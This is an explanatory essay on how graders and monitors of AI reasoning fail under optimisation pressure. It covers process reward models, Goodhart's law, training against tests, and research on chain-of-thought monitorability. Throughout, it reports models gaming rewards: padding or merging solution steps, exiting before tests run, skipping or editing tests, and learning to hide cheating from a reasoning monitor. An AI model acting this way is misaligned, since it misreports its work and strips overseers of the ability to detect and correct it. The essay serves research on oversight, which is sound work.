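*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. Models did not label steps well enough, and human labelling would not scale. The developers also write that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the training process. They still consider PRMs good at ranking finished solutions. They give no figures for the attempt and say that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

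DeepSeek instead used a reward calculated by fixed rules. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version, a program checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Over training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so strong answers did not require step rewards. The reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the main model, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, a small alignment tax, whereas OpenAI had reported a negative one.

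The language reward also shows that DeepSeek accepted some rewards for process. It objected to learned graders, and for reasoning tasks it avoided using them to grade outcomes as well. For tasks such as writing, which cannot be graded by a rule, it used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

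### Training hard against a step grader

Even ranking can expose a grader's mistakes, because a larger pool of solutions is more likely to contain a wrong one that the grader overrates. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the accuracy of Lightman and colleagues' ORM fell slightly as the pool grew. Their PRM held up, but it also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The model counted five ways to swap matching colours and answered 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour when he draws, but the PRM accepted the mistaken count.

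Reinforcement learning searches for such mistakes much more persistently. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models against generative graders, which write out their verdicts as text. Without restrictions on format, the models ended their solutions with unrelated problems they had already solved, and the reward went up.

Models also exploited the way step scores entered the reward in two other ways. In one version, the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and models broke simple operations into many tiny steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one averages 0.75. If the model splits the three correct steps into eleven, the average rises to 0.92 and the total reward by about 0.07, although the mistake is still there. In another version, the researchers divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1. Models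 then put the whole solution into one step, which earned 1.0.

The same work reports that a model trained against its process reward model did better on competition-level mathematics than one trained with known correct answers. A step grader with loopholes can therefore still provide a useful reward if developers find and close them, for instance by restricting the format or penalising extra steps.

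Anyone who reads the solutions can see padding and merged steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of a problem that is harder to detect, in which the PRM rewards steps that look plausible and the model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A grader may be especially prone to rewarding such steps when it scores work unlike its training data. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing PRMs typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

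A step score is therefore a proxy, like an answer score. It estimates whether reasoning is sound, and a model can learn to raise the estimate without improving the reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise says that models in training can exploit systematic errors in a process reward model (PRM), and it calls naive reliance on PRMs as the main reward problematic.

One response is to combine the two kinds of evidence. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a code-generation method in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code. A well-written solution that fails its tests then gets no reward for its reasoning. The baker's solution would qualify for the process reward because its answer is right, but it would lose points for its steps. A padded solution with a right answer would also qualify, so the formula for scoring steps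 must still avoid rewarding padding.

Cheaper labels can also weaken the distinction between process and outcome. Some researchers label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A mistaken step can get a good label if the model often repairs the mistake later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PRMs for agents also depend on eventual outcomes, because single actions are rarely clearly right or wrong. It proposes replacing the learned grader with fixed checks that each operation returns the right type of result. These checks are hard to game, but they cover only part of what makes a step sound. For example, a check that line 1 of the baker's solution returns a whole number would accept 46.

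### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof avoids estimation. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes each step so precisely that a program can verify whether it follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a short example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, repeats A from the first line, and concludes that B implies A. The program checks only whether each step follows, regardless of how convincing it looks, so a model cannot get an invalid step accepted by writing more fluently or dividing the proof differently.

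Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to produce step labels, then uses those labels to train a verifier that reads only natural-language proofs. The labels are more reliable than labels from another model and cheaper than labels from an expert. But the verifier is still a learned model, so a policy trained against it could learn to exploit its errors.

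Even an exact check covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. By default, Lean treats plain whole numbers as natural numbers, which have no negatives, and subtraction that would go below zero returns zero. If the baker makes 48 rolls and takes orders for 60, the baker is 12 rolls short, but a careless translation would let a model prove that 48 − 60 = 0 with every step valid. If the model also writes the formal statement, training can reward it for choosing one that is easy to prove, so someone has to compare the statement with the original question.

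## When does a measure stop working once decisions depend on it?

The models that padded their solutions to score higher with a step grader were not the first case of this problem. Economists and social scientists had seen measures fail once decisions depended on them long before anyone trained a language model. Three of these researchers described the problem in statements that people now quote as a single law, although their claims differ.

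### Three versions of one warning

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was discussing monetary policy, where central banks had relied on statistical relationships that then broke down. In a later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

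The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader conclusion at about the same time by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

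Campbell described how some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they had solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. This made the statistic less accurate and the sentencing less just. Campbell also noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the votes were protected by elaborate safeguards and the census by very few. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had much more reason to tamper with them.

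The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009), her paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. As more people come to expect that grade of every student, it becomes less informative about any one of them. A measure can fail in this way without any cheating. If every AI system considered for release passes a deception check, the check can't help a developer choose between them, even if they are all honest.

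None of the three versions specifies how much pressure a measure can take, or whether it matters how people apply the pressure.

### Four ways for a score to separate from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In an AI inspection, the goal might be an honest model and the proxy a good score from a monitor.

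Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy equals the true goal plus noise. Suppose a developer scores 100 versions of a model for honesty and keeps the best. The winner is probably more honest than average, but noise probably also raised its score. If honesty and noise both follow normal distributions and vary by the same amount, then on average only half of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from greater honesty. Choosing the winner still makes sense, but its score overstates its honesty. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because every inexact measure has it.

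In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. For example, an instrument may give wrong readings when the wind exceeds its design limit. A chain-of-thought monitor could have a similar limit. Among ordinary runs, those with fewer suspicious sentences probably contain less cheating. But a run with no written reasoning has the lowest possible count, and in that case the count is no evidence of honesty.

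Causal Goodhart happens when someone using a measure changes the process that made it informative. Suppose an intention to cheat leads a model to write down a plan, and the written plan sets off an alarm. If the developer trains the model never to mention hidden tests, the alarms stop, but the intention may remain. The training may break the correlation between alarms and intention even if that correlation was real.

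Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. Sometimes the agent has those goals from the start, like a model with a hidden aim that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. In other cases the incentive creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant name these cases after a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A model that learns to fool a monitor because the monitor's score is part of its reward is an example, even if it had no earlier tendency to deceive.

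The mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. Retesting the winner with fresh questions exposes much of the luck in its first score, though it does little against a model that recognises both tests.

### Discarding failures or training against the test

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott proposed a numerical example of the difference between two kinds of pressure. Developers have a list of ideas for training a model, most of them bad. If they pick one at random, the model has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning here that it behaves as they intend and has no conflicting aims of its own. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to evade, because a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

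Suppose the developers save the test for the end of training. If a model fails, they discard it and train a new one using another random idea. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Alternatively, the developers can penalize models during training for failing the test. Training then moves a failing model towards a version that passes, and for a misaligned model the nearest such version is also misaligned. Almost every model ends up passing, and about 10% of them are aligned, the same share as with no test. MacDermott considers this result probable but not certain, since it depends on the path that training takes, whereas the 50% follows directly from the assumptions.

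Discarding a model doesn't change the models that come after it, so the test remains as accurate as before. Training against the test produces a kind of model that the developers hadn't measured when they estimated the test's accuracy. But discarding models is expensive. If 18 of every 100 models pass, the developers would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes.

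One objection is that aligned models may be rarer than 10% and real tests may be weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, then about 2% of the passing models are aligned. MacDermott accepts this, but argues that discarding the models that fail uses whatever information the test provides, while training against the test probably wastes it. Developers could also combine tests. Passing seven independent tests of that strength would raise the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 56%, but tests with a shared blind spot would add much less.

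Another objection is that the training ideas may succeed or fail together, because alignment might be easy enough that most of them work or so hard that none do. A test helps choose between ideas only if some work and others don't. The reply is that even if alignment is easy, a few ideas will probably fail, so testing is still worthwhile.

That reply doesn't cover the pessimistic case. In an extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. Each failure is evidence that all the ideas are bad, but the developers will eventually get a pass anyway. Someone who hears only about that pass doesn't know about the earlier failures, which are the most important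 evidence.

Developers also use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get. This is a milder form of training against the test. MacDermott concedes this but argues that the process still involves a lot of trial and error. Machine-learning researchers reuse test sets in this way, and he thinks the resulting bias is usually much smaller than the bias from training on the test directly.

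### When developers patch a failing model

When a model fails one inspection, a company that has paid for a large training run is more likely to look for the cause, adjust the model and test it again than to throw it away. MacDermott's example doesn't include this option. The figures below add it for illustration, using invented success rates for the adjustments.

They start with the same 100 models but leave out the one aligned model that fails, which leaves 81 failing models, all misaligned. A patch can repair the fault, hide it from the test or do nothing. The developers discard any model that still fails.

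| Effect of patching the 81 misaligned failures | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches, all discarded | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Half hidden | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Half hidden, a quarter repaired | 29.25 | 49.5 | 37% |
| Three quarters repaired, none hidden | 69.75 | 9 | 89% |
| All hidden | 9 | 90 | 9% |

The same number of models pass in the third and fourth rows, about 79 of the 99, so a company that looked only at its pass rate could not tell whether 37% or 89% of the passing models were aligned. With these starting numbers, patching beats discarding only if it repairs more faults than it hides. Developers can aim for a repair when they understand why a model failed, but if they try changes until the score improves, they may repair the fault or hide it, whichever is easier.

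Alignment researchers have worked out a similar condition for training against a monitor. They divide models into aligned ones, misaligned ones that the monitor catches and misaligned ones that it misses. Training removes the second group, and its share of the probability has to go to the other two. In MacDermott's example those groups are about 10%, 81% and 9% of models. To keep the third group from growing, training must make the ratio of aligned models to undetected misaligned ones at least

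1 + P(caught) / P(aligned) = 1 + 0.81 / 0.10 = 9.1

times as large as it was before. The more often a monitor finds misaligned models, the more real improvement training has to produce, which is the opposite of what many people would expect. The condition concerns separately trained models, so many alarms from one model don't have the same implication. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can count the models that the monitor misses. Nor is leaving a known fault in place obviously safer. If the fault is frequent and each instance does little harm, training it away may be worth some loss of information.

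### Gaming and real improvement

A higher score can come from fixing a problem or from hiding it, so developers need to know which one an inspection encourages. Computer scientists have studied the same question for people who face automated decisions about loans, jobs or university places. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models such a decision as a game in which an institution chooses a rule, and people then change whatever the rule measures if they gain more than they give up. The institution tries to choose a rule that stays accurate after they do. In experiments on real data, rules designed this way were more accurate than standard ones even with only a small amount of gaming.

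That approach treats people's responses as gaming, but an applicant who prepares for a coding test by learning to program hasn't cheated anyone. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two by asking whether the response changes the quality that the institution cares about. A person with features *x* chooses the change *a* that maximises

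*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*)

where *f* is the score and *c* is the cost of the change. The rule encourages improvement if, after everyone has responded, the average true quality is higher than before. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that favours software engineers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If skilled people just tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores by contributing more without becoming more skilled. Past records may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules to encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as working out which features cause which.

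Written plans to cheat look more like the second case. They are an effect of the model's intention, so removing them need not change the intention. However, rewarding an effect can improve its cause. In one of the paper's models, a cause *X* affects quality, quality affects a feature *Z*, and people are scored only on *Z*. The average improvement is −*C*₁₂, where *C*₁₂ is the part of the effort that depends on changing *X* and *Z* together. When *C*₁₂ is negative, changing both takes less effort than changing *Z* alone, so people improve *X* to raise their score.

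Passing a test doesn't make an `is_prime` function correct, since the result is only an effect of how the agent wrote the function. With three visible tests, the easiest way to pass may be to store the three answers. Testing on thousands of hidden inputs measures the same thing, but writing a correct function is then probably easier than faking one.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes how a decision-maker can use people's gaming to learn which features cause the real outcome. If people raise a feature and the outcome doesn't change, that feature was not a cause. To apply this to an AI inspection, developers need to observe the real outcome, which is difficult when the outcome is the absence of a hidden aim. Researchers can partly address this with planted-fault models, which they have deliberately given a known hidden fault, by checking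 whether a method that improves the score also removes the fault.

### When two measures work better than one

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best choice. They imagine a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Each hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and each hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 to each score.

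If only the test counts, cheating is better than studying. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 to the average and an hour of either trick adds 1.5. When scores rise steadily with effort, as in this simple version, studying raises the grade more than either trick as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

To get the same scores as an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If studying added only 1 to each score, 20 minutes of each would be enough. The student could use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the scores further, so no rule that rewards higher scores could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule of this kind can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. If no weighted sum works, a more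 complicated formula won't help, and evaluators need different measures.

The result suggests that two AI inspections together might favour sound work even if each alone favours a trick. This can happen when a sound solution improves both the hidden-test result and the monitor's verdict, while each available trick improves only one of them. But a trick that adds 3 to both scores beats honest work under any weighting. For example, a persuasive false explanation might convince two language models that both judge the text. Campbell also expected several imperfect indicators to reduce corruption, but in this model they do so only if faking them all takes more effort than honest work.

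Secrecy is a weaker defence because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan note, people can learn about a hidden rule by watching its decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to agents who don't fully understand the rule, and to pass-or-fail decisions where agents want only a reasonably high chance of passing. Similarly, an inspection gives a developer seeking sign-off no further reason to improve a model once it is likely to pass.

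Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes that the agent finds its best response and that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort improves the measured result. Neither assumption fits AI training well. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a trick only after the AI system has tried it, so an easy trick may go unused for a long time. An inspection that has worked so far may therefore fail once the system happens to find the trick.

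### Effort that no score measures

Sometimes an important part of the work has no usable measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this case with a model of employment. A homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time and to work with care. Lateness is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail aren't. The homeowner could pay

*w* = *αx* + *β*

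where *x* is measured punctuality, *α* is the strength of the bonus and *β* is a fixed fee.

Under these assumptions, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus for punctuality. The contractor is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the homeowner asks. But even a small bonus gives the contractor a reason to put all of that effort into finishing on time. In the model, a job done with no care is worthless, so the homeowner gets nothing of value.

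That last assumption is extreme, but a version without it gives a similar warning. When only the first of two tasks has a measure, the best bonus for that task increases with

*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

*B*₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the benefit of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The fraction is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls for each unit added to the measured one. If working on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and a stronger bonus is justified. If the tasks compete, the bonus should be weaker, even when the measurement is perfectly accurate.

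It is easier to measure whether a coding agent passes tests than whether it warns the user about doubtful assumptions. Strongly rewarding the agent for passing could make these warnings rarer if they slow it down or cause it to stop before it earns the reward. Someone who checked only the tests would see steady improvement. This trade-off can arise even though a language model doesn't get tired like a contractor, because its runs have limited length and training that strengthens one behaviour can weaken another.

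The AI equivalent of a fixed fee is to leave inspection results out of the reward and rely on the model's existing habits, which can work only if those habits are reasonably good. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to restrict what the worker can do, which reduces the need for bonuses. Shin's removal of the batch-reading tool worked this way, raising compliance without rewarding it.

### What to ask about an inspection

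The damage from relying on an inspection depends partly on how much pressure it puts on the model to score well. Reading a few runs to find a fault puts no pressure on the model, although the developer's next change may. Choosing the best-scoring of ten finished models adds a little pressure, and training a model on the score for thousands of updates adds much more. DeepSeek limited this pressure by using its learned preference model only late in its final training stage.

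Researchers can estimate how much a failing model must change to pass an inspection without being repaired. They plant a fault in a model, train the model to pass, and record how quickly it succeeds with the fault intact. If a few updates are enough, a pass after heavy training is very weak evidence that a model is sound. A slow or unsuccessful attempt is more encouraging, but a different training method might still find an easier way.

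How hard a measure is to game matters only relative to how hard it is to improve. No honest solution could pass the altered tests that Zhong and colleagues used, so any pressure to pass was pressure to cheat. GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag the task instead. Developers may have no reliable way to fix a fault such as hidden deception. Demanding a better score then encourages concealment, however accurate the inspection was at first.

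A pass is also weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. If a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing each time because of random errors in the test, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Patching the model between attempts adds opportunities to hide the fault. A developer who reports a pass should also report how many versions failed first, what changed between them and whether the inspectors' findings guided the changes.

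## Does grading a model's reasoning make it less informative?

Researchers have measured how training affects inspection most directly for chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that we might expect this reasoning to be candid because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer. Training then favours whatever reasoning leads to good answers, and hiding a thought earns no extra reward. Grading the reasoning would change that. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls this source of evidence "a new and fragile opportunity". The paper warned that training pressure on the reasoning could stop it from revealing what the model was doing.

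### Measuring monitorability

To test that worry, researchers need to measure how informative the reasoning is. The broadest set of tests is in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning. If a model reasons openly in French, a monitor that doesn't know French can't use the reasoning.

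Each test needs a known right answer, which Guan and colleagues obtain in three ways. In an intervention test, they change the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they take a multiple-choice question and add a claim that a Stanford professor chose answer D. If the model then picks D much more often, the claim must have influenced it, and the monitor has to find signs of that influence in the reasoning.

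A process test uses problems with only a few known solutions. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three methods for solving it, each using particular results from relativity. A model that gets the speed right almost certainly used one of these methods, so the monitor should be able to find it in the text.

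In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. For example, an agent that passes one of the impossible coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

The score for all three is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate or recall, is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and TNR, the true negative rate, is how often it clears cases that don't. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 200 runs, and a monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones. Its score is TPR × TNR, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

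Accuracy would be misleading here because models misbehave at different rates. If the next version of the agent cheats in only 2 of 200 runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0.

Scores on intervention tests need adjusting because the model might have picked D anyway. Suppose it picks D in 20% of runs without the professor's opinion and in 80% of runs with it. At least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the D answers in the second group must be due to the opinion, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor's recall therefore counts as 1 if it flags at least 75% of them. If it flags 60%, its recall counts as 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. Process tests have no clear negatives, because a model with a wrong answer may have used a valid method but made an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1 for these tests, so only misses lower the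 score.

With GPT-5 as the monitor, scores were much better when it saw only the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally led to better scores than shorter reasoning. A developer can sometimes roughly match a larger model's ability with a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. This takes more computing power, one form of what the researchers call a monitorability tax. They used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have made OpenAI's own models look better in comparisons with others.

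### Which tests show whether a monitor catches misbehaviour?

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, argues that only the outcome-property tests measure monitorability. At best, an intervention test shows how well a model reports what influenced its answer, and a process test shows how fully it writes out its steps. A model could do both well on physics problems and still not mention in its reasoning that it was about to edit a test file.

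Guan and colleagues included harmless behaviour because misbehaviour may become too rare to measure as models improve. They hoped that tests of harmless behaviour would still give some indication of how visible misbehaviour would be. Correlations between the different kinds of test offer some support for this in current models. But those correlations might not hold for a model that has been under pressure to hide one particular thing, which is the case that matters most here.

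The critics also found practical problems when they tried intervention tests. These tests have to exclude questions on which the change to the prompt has too little effect. When the critics ran three DeepSeek models on 500 mathematics problems, only 3–5% of the problems qualified on average. Different problems qualify for different models, so comparing two models partly means comparing two sets of questions.

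Outcome-property tests can mislabel runs. Guan and colleagues tried to make coding tasks impossible by requiring a solution many times shorter or faster than a known one. In one task the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. The test would label that run as cheating, and a monitor that correctly cleared it would lose marks. Under a stricter limit of 20 characters, the model reasoned that the requirement must be a mistake and changed it to 2,000. That run is harder to label. The critics lean towards calling it cheating but found some of the model's arguments fairly convincing. People therefore need to check the labels in the tests that bear most directly on misbehaviour before relying on a small change in the score.

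### What happened when the monitor's verdict entered the reward

The best-known evidence that grading reasoning can make it less informative comes from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), also from OpenAI. OpenAI was training a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks that required it to add a feature so that all the tests passed. The researchers first had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the runs during training and look for signs of cheating, without including its verdict in the reward.

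The agent found two tricks that worked in nearly every task: exiting the program before all the tests had run, and making the test software skip tests. A simple text search could identify both in hindsight, so the researchers could count the cases the monitor missed.

| Evidence shown to the monitor | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Combined recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
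| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of alarms that the text search confirmed. It was slightly lower for the monitor with access to reasoning, but that doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms, because both monitors checked for any kind of cheating and the search covered only these two tricks. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them.

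Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced agent on tasks that deliberately let it edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. A run counted as cheating if the final code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This time the monitor, GPT-4o, saw only the agent's reasoning. When the reward depended on the tests alone, cheating increased steadily, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of it because the agent wrote openly about what it intended.

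In the comparison run, the agent had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. It produced more correct solutions than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor's recall fell to nearly zero, and the agent's reasoning read like ordinary planning even in runs where it later changed a test.

Training had removed some of the cheating and hidden the rest. Baker and colleagues could tell removed cheating from hidden cheating because they had designed the tasks so that a program could detect cheating without reading the reasoning.

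The researchers also tried using the monitor to filter finished work. They let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and took the first solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions with this filter than the other agent did, and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, however, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the other agent's rate stayed low. The filter remained informative for the agent that had not trained against it, much as MacDermott's example of discarding failed models would suggest. But filtering that agent's work took a lot of computation, because midway through training it often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

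Stopping early would have kept the benefit of grading and avoided most of the damage. But a developer needs an independent measure of cheating to know when to stop, and a developer who had one for every task would have less need for a monitor.

Concealment was fairly easy in this experiment because editing a test is simple, though a monitor with access to the agent's actions could have seen it. More complex cheating might require the agent to plan in writing, where a monitor could read it. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

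Their findings also complicate the safety case OpenAI made for process supervision in 2023. Including a monitor in the reward is a form of process supervision, and here it made the reasoning less useful as evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the chain of thought unrestricted and using it only for monitoring. They acknowledge that they applied a much weaker form of pressure themselves by fixing the loopholes the monitor had found, since cheating that the monitor missed would survive those fixes. They saw no evidence that this pressure had affected the reasoning.

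### When only the output affects the reward

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it from the effects of training. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how a model writes one can also change the other, an effect called feedback spillover.

The research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (lukemarks, jacob_drori et al., 2025) found that, in toy environments, penalising a model's output can also make its reasoning less informative. In one case, the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had completed a task by cheating. Its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too, even though nobody had graded the reasoning. Information could disappear from the reasoning even when it was relevant to completing the task.

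Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the result had many caveats. The cheating was easy and probably required little or no reasoning, so the model lost little by leaving it out. The experiment also used only one task, which allowed the model to learn habits specific to it. Both points limit how far the result extends to difficult work. Still, commercial models' ordinary training includes penalties for what they tell users, so the conditions for spillover are common, though its size is unknown.

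The reasoning can also become less informative when no part of the reward penalises disclosure. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports experiments with small Qwen models trained on three kinds of task with deliberate loopholes. The coding tasks had two visible tests and one hidden test, which showed whether the solution was general. The checker for difficult mathematics problems accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The third kind of task was translating mathematical statements into Lean, and the checker accepted anything that compiled, including translations that kept none of the original meaning.

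With the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks. The models wrote sensible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. A plausible explanation is that writing a negative number takes no thought. Once such answers earned the full reward, nothing in training required the answer to follow from the reasoning. The researchers had encouraged the models to find some of the loopholes, with hints in the mathematics prompts and examples of cheating before the coding runs, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen unprompted.

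### Training that did little or no harm

Larger models and more ordinary training have given more encouraging results. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability at intervals during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. OpenAI did not directly optimize the style or content of the reasoning in either run. The average monitorability score rose considerably at the start of both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the Codex Max run. The scores largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning.

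Results on three of the simpler tests got worse over the o3 run. In two of them, this was probably because the model was writing less. In the third, which checked whether the model would deliberately underperform, the behaviour had become so rare that the monitor had almost nothing to detect. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning does not materially reduce monitorability at this scale, but they stress that they studied only two runs.

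*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found an increase, in models trained with rewards that a program could verify. Excessively hard tasks brought almost no gain compared with tasks of medium difficulty, and allowing longer texts during training sometimes reduced the gain even as performance improved. The paper links the increase to the models coming to reason in narrower, more predictable patterns. That would make the text easier to interpret without making the models more likely to disclose things, so the increase may be a poor guide to how a model would behave under pressure to hide something.

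Even direct pressure sometimes had only a small effect. Guan and colleagues trained models of about o4-mini's size to obscure their reasoning, to check whether their tests would detect a decline. One run rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. The overall score fell sharply, mainly because the reasoning became much shorter. Another run penalised any mention of three topics, including reward hacking, and only one of the 13 tests showed a decline.

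The researchers suspect the damage was limited because those topics seldom came up in the training tasks, so the model rarely incurred the penalty. The run is therefore weak evidence that narrow pressure is safe. The one test whose score fell also used the impossible coding tasks, where the monitor has to detect cheating. The average over all 13 tests barely moved, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed a loss in the area the penalty targeted.

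### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

If penalising suspicious reasoning encourages models to hide it, developers might instead reward reasoning that explains what the model does next. The information-theory paper proposes a way to do this without a monitor or any labelled examples of cheating. The aim is to increase

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

where *X* is the prompt, *Z* is the reasoning and *O* is the output. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

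To estimate it, the model attempts each problem 16 times. For each attempt, the training program calculates how probable the output *o* is after the reasoning *z* that came before it. It compares this with the average probability of the same output after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning:

score = log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [average of *p*(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*)]

Suppose the model answers 33, and the probability of that answer is 0.8 after the model's own reasoning but averages 0.2 across all 16 pieces of reasoning. The score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If the model instead answers −50, which is equally probable after each of the 16, the score is log 1 = 0. Sensible reasoning followed by an unrelated answer therefore earns no bonus. The researchers adjust the score for the length of the output, cap it and add it to the task reward.

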